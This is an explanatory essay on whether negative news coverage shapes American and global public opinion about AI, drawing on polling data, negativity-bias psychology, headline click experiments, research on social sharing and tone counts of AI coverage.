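# How negative news coverage shapes public views of AI risks and benefits

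## The argument and the state of public opinion on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with human thinking, such as writing text, answering questions and recognising images. Americans have used it far more since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have also become more worried about it. A common explanation is that journalists report accidents and dangers more readily than things that go right, so people who know AI mainly from the news end up with too negative a view of it. In a longer version of the argument, this distorted view also leads the public to do a poor job of controlling the technology and the companies that build it.

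### Rising use, souring opinion

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 and found that roughly a quarter used AI chatbots every day. The share who used them at all was 49%, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The size of the increase is a little uncertain because Pew Research Center (2026) changed its question in 2026; it had previously asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. Despite this growth in use, only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

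A month later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same combination in telephone interviews with 1,397 adults. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported that the share using AI tools for research had risen from 37% to 51%. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55% in under a year.

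AI use can rise while opinion of AI worsens. A student can use a chatbot for an essay and still think chatbots are bad for students. The two trends could also partly reflect different groups of people, and Tech Newsday notes that most of those who do not use chatbots are 50 or older. But this cannot fully explain the trends, because opinion has worsened most among people under 30, and most of them use chatbots.

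The longest American record of these feelings comes from a question that Pew Research Center (2026) has put to national samples six times. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" one of three things, and the answers on offer are "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". The results, in percent of U.S. adults:

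| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Over the whole period, concern rose by 15 points and excitement fell by half. The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". This slight difference matters less because the big change came later, between two surveys with the same wording.

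Concern among American adults jumped 14 points in the eight months or so after December 2022 and has since moved by no more than two, which is about the margin of error of the 2026 survey (1.8 points either way). The market research firm Ipsos, which tracks attitudes in 32 countries, describes a similar history in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), with a sudden shift around the arrival of ChatGPT and little change since. Anyone who attributes the rise to a steady stream of bad news has to explain why that news stopped having this effect on most American adults in the middle of 2023. A sudden burst of coverage could have caused the jump, but so could millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time, and the timing alone does not separate the two.

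Young adults are the exception to the plateau in concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2021, 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among adults 65 and older, the share rose from 43% in 2021 to 61% in 2023, then changed little, at 59% in 2026.

### What the wording does to the figures

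Pew found 52% of Americans concerned about AI and 9% excited. To find out how much of that gap comes from the way Pew asks, Max Roser, the founder of the data website Our World in Data, collected five recent American surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) includes only polls with probability samples, in which the pollster picks respondents at random. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in poll, and the results can be very unreliable. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random panel.

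All five surveys came out negative on balance, though by very different margins. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% did. The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked 3,270 adults in May whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. 52% chose "equal", 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, leaving at most 11% for any other answer. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by about three to two in Quinnipiac's.

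Some of that gap must come from the middle option, which mildly hopeful people can choose instead. But one poll asked about feelings and another about harm, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the answer options, as an experiment with two versions of one question could. The negative lean in opinion is more certain than its size. Strong views also lean negative. In a survey that Ipsos ran in October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The parties differ only a little, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited in Pew's June survey.

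The recent trend also depends on the survey. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then returned to 39%. Pew's trend is flat over those years, while Quinnipiac's rises steeply at the end. Gallup and Quinnipiac both support the claim that Americans turned against AI in 2026, but Gallup's figure only returned to about its 2023 level. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI has risen from 64% in 2024 to 70% now.

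### The rest of the world

People in most other countries are more optimistic about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results of a survey that Gallup is running with Microsoft, which sells AI products. The survey will eventually cover 140 countries, and optimism outweighed concern across the first 37. More adults reported positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), and in 25 countries most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

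The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Several other Western countries, including the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, had a positive balance but still ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries also use AI.

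Gallup first tested a question on whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) reports that when interviewers put this question to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about several emotions, such as happiness, sadness and worry, and skipped these for people who had never heard of AI.

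When people can report hope and worry separately, someone who is mostly hopeful and somewhat uneasy can say yes to both. On Pew's question, the same person has to choose between being more concerned, more excited, or equally both. The two pollsters' results can therefore look opposed even when the underlying opinions are much the same. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Those results don't look optimistic, but Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people in a 47-country study were optimistic and 61% were worried. Respondents in that study could report both feelings, and because the two shares add up to 129%, at least 29% must have done so.

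People's expectations of AI can also be more negative than their feelings about it. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published five days before Gallup's results, reports on a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries. The survey found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality, with concern most widespread in high-income countries.

Despite their different methods, the surveys show that Americans are more negative about AI than people in most other countries, but not that the world is cheerful about AI and America gloomy. Gallup asked the same set of questions in all 37 countries, so the format cannot explain why the United States fell on the negative side when 34 others did not. The Ipsos, Melbourne and Pew surveys also all show more unease in rich Western countries than elsewhere.

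A simple version of the news explanation has trouble accounting for this. If people everywhere pay more attention to bad news than to good, and journalists everywhere supply it, Americans should be no more worried than Indians or Colombians. The explanation also needs some difference between countries. American coverage of AI might be more negative, or Americans might react to it more strongly. Gault leans towards the first possibility, and mentions months of public statements by AI promoters and company insiders that the technology could end all life on Earth. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that people who already live with a lot of worry and stress may carry it over to AI, and that the data cannot show how much of the response is about AI at all. The data also cannot show why frequent users trust AI more and worry about it less. Using AI may reassure people, or people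 already at ease with it may use it more.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument that negative news has misled the public about AI, to the cost of democracy, has six premises.

1. News selects and rewards the negative. Journalists choose bad events over good ones, and audiences read and share them more.
2. Coverage of AI is disproportionately negative.
3. Dread, unfamiliarity and ease of recall give that coverage extra weight. People fear catastrophes they cannot control and technologies they do not understand, and they remember a vivid failure more easily than a thousand uneventful successes.
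4. The coverage changes what people believe about AI.
5. The resulting beliefs are inaccurate.
6. Democratic oversight suffers. Oversight here means the control that voters, legislatures, regulators, courts and public scrutiny exert over those who develop and use AI.

The full conclusion depends on all six premises, so it is less likely than it sounds. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%.

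Parts of the argument could be true even if others are false. The first four premises explain why people worry, but they could all be true of a public that worries exactly as much as it should, since the news might have taught people about real risks. The second premise could be false and the fourth still true if a few frightening stories outweighed many pleasant ones. Inaccurate beliefs also don't necessarily lead to bad oversight. Exaggerated fear might push a legislature to pass sensible rules it would otherwise have put off, and misplaced calm can do harm too. Polls on regulation and the speed of AI development bear more directly on the link between beliefs and oversight than polls on feelings do.

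### Risk, concern and tone

Much of the dispute over these premises comes from confusing risk with perceived risk. Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Perceived risk is what people believe the risk to be, and it can change while the risk itself stays the same. For example, a town's residents can feel less safe after a burglary makes the front page, even if the burglary rate hasn't changed.

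Concern also differs from a judgement of probability. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat. Roser adds these up and writes that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" of this kind. That is probably a fair interpretation, but respondents reported concern rather than a belief about risk. People may be very concerned about a chance they put at one in a thousand, given what is at stake, or may have decided not to think about one they put at one in ten. We therefore cannot infer from the 73% what probabilities, if any, respondents had in mind.

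This is crucial for the fifth premise. A feeling of concern can be reasonable or excessive, but later events can't prove it false, as they can a prediction. Pew also asked in June 2026 what AI would do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% said there would be fewer, up from 64% in 2024. That prediction can be checked in 2046. (Gallup's figure for the next ten years is 79%. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it, which may explain why its figure is lower despite the longer period.) Even this question covers only which outcome people expect, not how many jobs they think will be lost or how confident they are. So the best-known number in the debate, the 52% who are more concerned than excited, cannot by itself show that the public is mistaken about anything. Showing that would require the public's forecasts and something to compare them with,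 such as experts' forecasts or the events themselves.

The tone of a news article is separate from its accuracy. Tone is how positive or negative the article is about its subject, and researchers score it by hand or with software. A newspaper report that a hospital's AI system has been missing tumours is negative in tone, but it may be correct in every detail, and if the system misses many tumours, the story deserves its prominence. A cheerful article about a new product, copied from the company's press release, may be entirely false.

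Accurate stories can also mislead when taken together. If a newspaper runs ten reports in a year about hospital AI systems that failed and none about the forty that worked, its readers will think these systems fail more often than they do. The second premise is that AI coverage misleads in this way, and a count of negative articles is not enough to establish it. Whether 60 percent negative coverage is too much or too little depends on how well AI has performed, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about the coverage.

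## Why news favours the negative

The argument assumes that news outlets select and reward negative stories. The usual explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more attention or weight than equally strong good information. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) gives the example that a cockroach's brief touch ruins a good meal, but touching a plate of cockroaches with even the most delicious food doesn't make them fit to eat.

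Rozin and Royzman describe four forms of negativity bias. A bad event has more force than a good event of the same size. As events approach, bad ones also seem to get worse faster than good ones get better, though the evidence for this is thin. People have a richer vocabulary for bad things. Finally, people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, which Rozin and Royzman call negativity dominance. For example, suppose that losing $100 feels as bad to someone as winning $150 feels good. If both happen on the same day, the two feelings should cancel out, but negativity dominance would leave the person unhappy. If the same holds for reading, an article about AI that gave one benefit and one equally weighty harm would leave a slightly bad impression.

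In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on moods, relationships, learning and health, and concluded that bad events generally affect people more than good ones. In one study they cite, people who had a bad day tended to feel worse the next day too, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. They explain this in evolutionary terms, since overlooking a danger even once may be fatal, while overlooking an opportunity may only lead to regret.

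The two reviews seem to differ on how general the bias is. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions. In an interview for the British Psychological Society's *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’*, one of the reviewers knew of several researchers who had since hoped to find an exception but had failed. Rozin and Royzman call the bias "far from universal" and point out that people use positive words more often and have more good experiences than bad ones. Most of this disagreement goes away if the bias concerns only good and bad events of equal size, because many small good events can still outweigh a single bad one.

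Comparing the effects of good and bad events is difficult because the events must be of equal size. Sums of money are easy to match, since $100 lost equals $100 gained. But Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad. Claims about AI news have the same problem, because there is no agreed number of correct diagnoses that balances one wrongful arrest.

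Negativity bias is broader than loss aversion, the tendency to be more upset about losing $50 than pleased about gaining $50. Rozin and Royzman treat loss aversion as one instance of the bias. A person who reads about a train crash in another country has lost nothing but still finds the crash more gripping than a report of a new railway line.

Negativity bias differs from pessimism, the expectation that things will go badly, so even an optimist may turn to an accident report first. It also differs from sensationalism, a style of reporting that exaggerates to attract attention. Sensationalism can exaggerate good news as well as bad, as in the headline "AI cures cancer".

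### What journalists supply

Journalists shape the supply of negative news by what they select and how they word it. They choose events using rough criteria called news values, one of which is negativity. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, summarises decades of research on these choices. It reports that very negative, very large or unexpected events move up the running order and onto front pages, and that television producers lead with crime and violence because these stories hold an audience.

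Editors who chose stories only for being unexpected would still favour bad news. Rozin and Royzman note that bad events are much rarer than good ones. Most planes land safely, so a newspaper that covered only surprising flights would mostly cover those that went wrong. The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* calls good news "nearly synonymous with the absence of news".

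Timing also favours negative news. A crash happens on a particular day, and reporters can file a story that evening. If a hospital's software gets half a percentage point better at finding tumours every year, the improvement is gradual and there is no obvious day to report it. After ten years it may have done more good than the crash did harm, and it may never have made a headline.

AI may be a partial exception to this rule, because much of the good news about it is sudden. Companies launch products on fixed dates and send journalists press releases beforehand, and a new model that can do something no earlier model could is a large and unexpected development. We therefore cannot tell from the general habits of newsrooms whether coverage of AI leans negative.

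Selection alone can make news coverage of AI mostly negative, even when every story is accurate. Suppose 100 AI events happen in a month, 60 good and 40 bad, and editors run stories on 10% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. They publish 6 good stories and 12 bad ones, so two thirds of the stories are bad although only 40% of the events were.

The calculation works for any numbers. Multiply the ratio of bad to good events by the ratio of the rates at which editors run them:

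(40 ÷ 60) × (30% ÷ 10%) = 2 bad stories for every good one.

Suppose news outlets publish two stories about bad events for every story about a good one. A reader who knew that editors were three times as likely to cover a bad event as a good one could divide the published ratio by three to find the true ratio, which is two bad events to three good ones. Hardly any readers know how strongly editors favour bad events, and researchers rarely know either, because they can count published stories but usually have no list of the events that editors passed over.

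Editors might also be right to prefer the bad events. If the 40 bad events included wrongful arrests and the 60 good ones were mostly small software updates, a newspaper that covered both at the same rate would serve its readers poorly. The threefold preference misleads readers only if they treat the share of bad stories as an estimate of the share of bad events.

Misleading headlines can produce nearly the same result even when editors select stories without bias. Suppose editors run 10% of the good events and 10% of the bad, which gives 6 good stories and 4 bad ones. If they then put gloomy headlines on half of the good stories, 7 of the 10 look negative. Software that scores headlines for tone would find roughly the same share of negative stories as before. Readers can catch a misleading headline by reading the article, but they cannot tell from the articles that editors in the earlier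 example ignored 90% of the good events and only 70% of the bad.

News outlets' output leans negative on average. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* (2024) classed about 47% of news organisations' posts over a decade as negative and 26% as positive. These posts advertise articles, so they may be gloomier than the articles themselves. The figures also don't show how much of the negativity comes from the choice of stories and how much from the wording.

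Audiences notice that news leans negative, though more in some countries than in others. Van der Meer and Hameleers (2024), in *Misinformation perceived as a bigger informational threat than negativity*, asked 2,979 people in seven countries what percentage of all news is about negative events, and the average guess was 53%. The average was between 56% and 63% in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but 36% in the United States. These guesses are a poor measure of what newspapers print, and the question covered all news, not just news about AI. Even so, the results don't support the idea that Americans worry more about AI than Europeans do because they notice more bad news.

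### What readers click

*How should we approach negative news in the media?* (2025) reports that headlines appear to have become more negative over time. Human psychology can hardly have changed that quickly, but events may have got worse, and publishers have learned to measure audience demand by tracking clicks on each headline.

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, was a pioneer of testing headlines on its visitors. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a single story. They picked the most promising, and the site showed these at random to different visitors and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained the records of 22,743 of these trials, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The trials showed visitors about 105,000 variants a total of more than 370 million times and produced 5.7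 million clicks.

According to the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds the data, each variant paired a headline with an image, and in many trials only the image changed. Robertson and colleagues dropped the trials with a single headline and merged duplicates, which left 12,448 trials with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million impressions.

They then counted emotional words, using a standard dictionary of 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "pretty". The software reversed the score after a negation, so "not happy" counted as negative. Because each trial compared headlines for the same story, the story's subject could not explain the differences between them. The researchers also committed to their hypotheses before they saw this part of the data, so they could not change them to fit the results.

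In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

Robertson and colleagues modelled the odds of a click, so the 2.3% increase for each additional negative word is relative, not a rise of 2.3 percentage points. Across all the trials, 100,000 impressions produced an average of about 1,540 clicks (5.7 million divided by 370 million). One more negative word would add about 35 clicks, which is 2.3% of 1,540. In the trials they analysed, the average click rate was slightly lower, at 1.39%, so the gain would be about 32 clicks. A rise of 2.3 percentage points would have meant 2,300 extra clicks, more than doubling the traffic.

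The effect of negative words is real but small, and other features of a headline matter far more. For one story about marijuana, Upworthy's most successful headline had a click rate of 0.94%, more than 60% higher than the 0.58% for its least successful. But small gains add up for a business that depends on clicks. If one extra negative word in every headline had raised clicks by 2.3% across all the trials, Upworthy would have gained about 130,000 clicks.

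Robertson and colleagues expected words of anger, fear and sadness in headlines to attract clicks. Sad words did, but words associated with fear reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. This matters for AI because a warning that machines could escape human control is frightening rather than sad. The experiment offers no evidence that putting more fear into a headline about AI would win more readers. However, it compared only different headlines for the same story, so it cannot show whether readers avoid frightening stories.

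The main result has the same limit, because Upworthy tested different wordings for the same event. It did not test whether readers prefer bad events to good ones, a preference that would encourage the editors in the invented example to run 30% of the bad events and 10% of the good. The most rigorous evidence on demand is therefore about wording, which a careful reader can see through, rather than about which events get covered.

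An outlet can have a measured incentive to publish negative news without fully following it. Negative headlines drew more clicks at Upworthy, but the site presented itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%).

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), who had published the archive, reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that 7,004 of its tests, 22% of the total, may not have been properly randomised. The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Between June 2013 and January 2014 it seems to have shown everyone the same version of a page for a while before switching to the next. If so, people who saw different headlines visited at different times, and the time of the visit could have affected how many clicked.

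Matias (2024) reports that Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful trials and got nearly identical results. A separate team, which had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, also found that negative emotion words raised clicks, and its results held up too. Robertson and colleagues had begun as two independent groups, which submitted almost identical findings to the same journal in the same week and then joined forces, according to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*.

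However, all of these teams used Upworthy's data. Their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show how readers of other publications behave. The trials are more than eleven years old and come from a single publisher with an unusual style. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks towards the end of the period, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its tricks worked best while they were new. If readers tired of those headlines within two years, they may well respond differently to negative words today.

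### How viewers react

A laboratory study by Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, covers much more of the world. The researchers recruited 1,156 people in 17 countries, including Brazil, China, Ghana, India, Russia and the United States. To get beyond the usual students, they found participants in Ghanaian marketplaces and set up their equipment in a shed on an Indian construction compound, as Khan (2019) reported in *Why does so much news seem negative?*

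Each person watched seven BBC news reports in random order while wearing headphones and finger sensors. Five were international, and two, one positive and one negative, were about the viewer's own country. The sensors measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and indicates arousal. They also measured changes in heart rate, which the researchers used as a sign of attention. On average, both measures were higher during the negative reports.

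Participants varied a lot around the average. Khan reported that roughly two in five showed either no bias or a bias towards positive news. Soroka told Khan that most people do not want mostly negative news all the time, and that outlets could probably include more good news without losing their audience.

These individual differences had little to do with where people lived, according to Warren (2019), in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market for…* A stronger American reaction to bad news in general is therefore unlikely to explain why Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a related study across 17 countries, Fournier and Soroka (2020) found no strong support for a link between the bias and being on the left or the right, which is consistent with the small gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI.

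Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) got a weaker result when they tried to repeat the main finding in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*. They showed four of the original clips to participants in the Netherlands and analysed the responses of 97. Two clips were negative, about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and two were positive, about the release of zoo gorillas into the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. Negative news raised skin conductance by less than half as much as in the original study, and the effect was not statistically significant.

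The Dutch study is weak evidence against the original because it had so few participants. Its range of plausible values included both zero and the earlier estimate. When Dubèl and colleagues pooled the two datasets, they still found a small effect, but the original study supplied about 94% of the pooled observations, so the combined result was always likely to resemble the original. The original study itself found a significant skin response in only nine of its 17 countries.

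The Dutch viewers' own reports are harder to reconcile with the usual account that bad news stirs people up more. On a nine-point scale of how stirred up they felt, their ratings averaged 6.45 for the positive clips and 4.76 for the negative ones. These ratings were almost unrelated to their skin responses. The negative clips did reliably make people feel bad. Viewers rated them as far more unpleasant, and the muscle that pulls the eyebrows into a frown was more active while they watched them.

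Neither laboratory study let participants choose what to watch, and a racing pulse doesn't show that someone wants to see more. Surveys come closer to measuring what people want. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* reports on surveys in the United States, Canada and Sweden in which some people leaned towards negative stories much more than others did. Part of this difference persisted when researchers questioned the same people again. Audiences therefore vary in how much bad news they want, and a publisher could make a living from people at either end of that range.

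### What people share

People may share different stories from the ones they click on, because friends can see what they share. Research on sharing finds much larger effects than the Upworthy trials did. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) studied 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post*, published between 2019 and 2021. Software labelled each article as negative or not, and the researchers estimated how often people posted links to it on Facebook and Twitter, adjusting for the article's other features. Negative articles received 1.91 times as many shares as other articles, with 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter.

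The invented newspaper published 12 bad stories and 6 good ones. If its readers had the same preference, sharing each bad story 1.91 times as often as each good one, about 79% of the shared links would be bad, compared with 67% of the stories and 40% of the events. Someone who followed AI only through links from friends would see almost four bad stories for every good one, and again, all of them could be accurate.

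The true figure may be lower. Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story, while Watson and colleagues compared articles about different events. People may share a report on a deadly new virus because it is important rather than because it is negative. Watson and colleagues still found an effect in analyses that controlled for topic, but topic is a crude measure of importance. Their data also come largely from the COVID-19 pandemic, when bad news was unusually useful to readers.

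Watson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research was mixed. Berger and Milkman found that positive articles in *The New York Times* were more likely to reach its "most emailed" list. Trilling and colleagues found that positivity predicted shares of Dutch news better than negativity did, and Jung and colleagues found no significant effect in more than 4,400 Facebook posts by American and British news sources. Even in the 2024 data, the pattern depends on the subject. People shared negative articles about politics and world news more, but the results for sport went in both directions. The pattern for politics may therefore not hold for news about AI.

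Watson and colleagues also suggest that journalists notice which of their articles spread and write more negative ones as a result. Reader demand would then influence what newsrooms supply, and the whole premise depends on some link of that kind. But they did not test this, and their data cover only what readers did with articles, not how newsrooms responded.

### People who stop reading

Some people respond to bad news by avoiding it. Dubèl and colleagues warn that the bad feelings they recorded can lead to news fatigue and eventually to people giving up news altogether. However, Watson and colleagues cite research in which readers who said they wanted more positive news still chose negative articles. The same person can do both, choosing negative stories at first and giving up news later.

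The Upworthy trials could not detect whether negative headlines drove readers away for good. They measured clicks per impression, so a visitor who tired of the site and never came back was missing from both counts. Researchers cannot look for the people who left, because the archive holds only totals for each package. A 2.3% gain in clicks per visit would become an overall loss if gloomier headlines drove away more than about one visit in 45. Whether they do is unknown, so it is unclear whether negativity increases total clicks in the long run.

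People who avoid the news see fewer stories about AI, good or bad, so newspapers cannot directly account for their worries. They may still hear the stories from others, though, and retelling can make them more negative. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* (2025) describes experiments in which people passed stories from one person to the next along a chain. Events that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad at first became negative as the stories were retold.

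## Whether coverage of AI is negative

General newsroom habits cannot show whether coverage of AI leans positive or negative, so researchers have counted articles of each kind. Most of these counts find more positive articles than negative ones, which counts against the argument's second premise. But the margin varies widely, and some newspapers have published more negative articles than positive ones.

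### How researchers measure tone

The simplest way to measure tone is with a word list, as Robertson and colleagues did for Upworthy's headlines. Software subtracts the number of negative words in a text from the number of positive ones. The invented headline "AI detects deadly cancer early" would score minus two, because a typical list marks "deadly" and "cancer" as negative and the other three words as neutral. Hardly any reader would take the headline as bad news about AI, but this method counts the negative words without identifying what they describe.

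Word lists can also score bad news as positive. In "AI helps scammers win trust", a list might count "helps", "win" and "trust" as positive words. Word lists can therefore make coverage of some subjects, but not all, look more negative than it is. In medicine, for example, good news often names diseases. If a newspaper ran 80 stories about AI finding tumours and 20 about AI missing them, a word list could score all 100 as negative.

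A trained classifier is software that learns from texts people have labelled. With enough labelled headlines about medicine, it can learn that "detects" followed by a disease is usually good news. A classifier trained on film reviews, where "deadly" is an insult, would probably misclassify such headlines, as the word list does.

Researchers can also use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to classify headlines. If they ask whether the cancer headline is good or bad news about AI, the model will almost certainly label it "good". The result is harder to predict if they ask only whether the tone is positive, so the wording of the question matters, as in a poll.

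Human coders understand the headline without difficulty, but they are slow and they disagree with one another. To check them, researchers give several coders the same texts and correct their rate of agreement for luck. One such measure, Brennan and Prediger's kappa, works as follows for *k* possible labels:

kappa = (agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Two coders who label headlines positive, neutral or negative at random would agree about a third of the time. If two coders agree on 80% of headlines, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.70. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

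Results can reverse depending on whether people or software classify the articles. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) tried both on 2,594 articles from November 2020 to November 2022, drawn from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of the articles. For each interpretation, they recorded whether it favoured AI and its frame, meaning the aspect of AI it stressed, such as progress or economic consequences. Agreement between coders, measured by kappa, was 0.70. Software sorted the articles' vocabulary into 100 topics, each with a sentiment, and two of the researchers assigned each topic to a frame after reading its 15 most characteristic words.

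Hand coding and software gave fairly similar results for what the articles in the eight newspapers covered. Progress was the most common frame by both methods, with 35.5% of the total by hand and 29.6% by software. But the coders judged articles about progress and the economy mostly favourable to AI, while the software rated them mostly not favourable. Zai and colleagues trust the coders on this point because the software scored combinations of words without their context, which is also the problem with the cancer headline.

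### What the counts found

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, the largest recent count of headlines, classed 18.3% of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 as positive and 5.1% as negative. The rest, more than three quarters, had no clear tone. Three Danish journalists, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), did a smaller count by hand for *Covering AI in Danish business*, reading the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students read 208 whole articles from three American newspapers, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and judge whether benefits or costs dominated.

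CARMA, a company that sells media analysis, has published two rounds of worldwide figures on AI coverage. The 2025 round covered 12,000 articles, according to *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* (Middle East AI News). The newer round, published in *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026.

| Study | Material | Period | Judged by | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
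|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US dailies | July 2021–June 2022 | People | 46 | 37 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024–July 2025 | Software | 18 | 5 |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 articles on AI in Danish companies | 2025 | People | 47 | 21 |
| Sanchis, earlier round | 12,000 articles worldwide | 2025 | CARMA | 57 | 13 |
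| Sanchis, newer round | 6,006 articles worldwide | January–June 2026 | CARMA | 47 | 28 |

Positive coverage is more common than negative coverage in every row, by nearly four to one among the 20,581 headlines but only five to four in the American dailies. GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* gives a less detailed result that fits this pattern, describing 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch as cautiously optimistic overall.

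Two of the three American dailies, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, were exceptions and stressed costs more often than benefits, though benefits still dominated in about a third of their articles. None of these figures supports the view that the press is overwhelmingly hostile to AI.

Coverage in CARMA's data became less favorable to AI between 2025 and early 2026, as the positive share fell by 10 points and the negative share more than doubled. Part of the change could come from a different mix of countries, since the number of national markets rose from 37 to 45. CARMA also has a commercial interest in the subject, because its report is for public relations departments and includes advice on protecting a company's reputation, which is easier to sell when coverage is becoming more negative. That is a reason to want a second source for the increase, but not to assume that CARMA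 invented it.

### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much of each article researchers read. A headline has room for about ten words, and many headlines about AI simply announce something. Whole articles usually contain both good and bad. Among the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 18% mentioned only benefits and 15% only drawbacks, while about half mentioned both but leaned one way. An article about a product launch with a cheerful headline and four paragraphs of doubts would count as positive in the Danish journalists' analysis but might count as negative in the American study.

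The subject matters even more. The Danish search found only articles that linked AI to a Danish company, so it excluded stories about schools or politics unless a business was involved. A third of the articles it found were about strategy and market position. Vestergaard and colleagues found more critical coverage when the topic was regulation or employees, and more positive coverage in trade magazines than elsewhere. The 20,581 headlines also lean towards business, as two of their five main themes were stocks and investment, and market growth and forecasts. A headline predicting that the market for AI chips will double is positive, but it does little to reassure a parent who is worried about AI.

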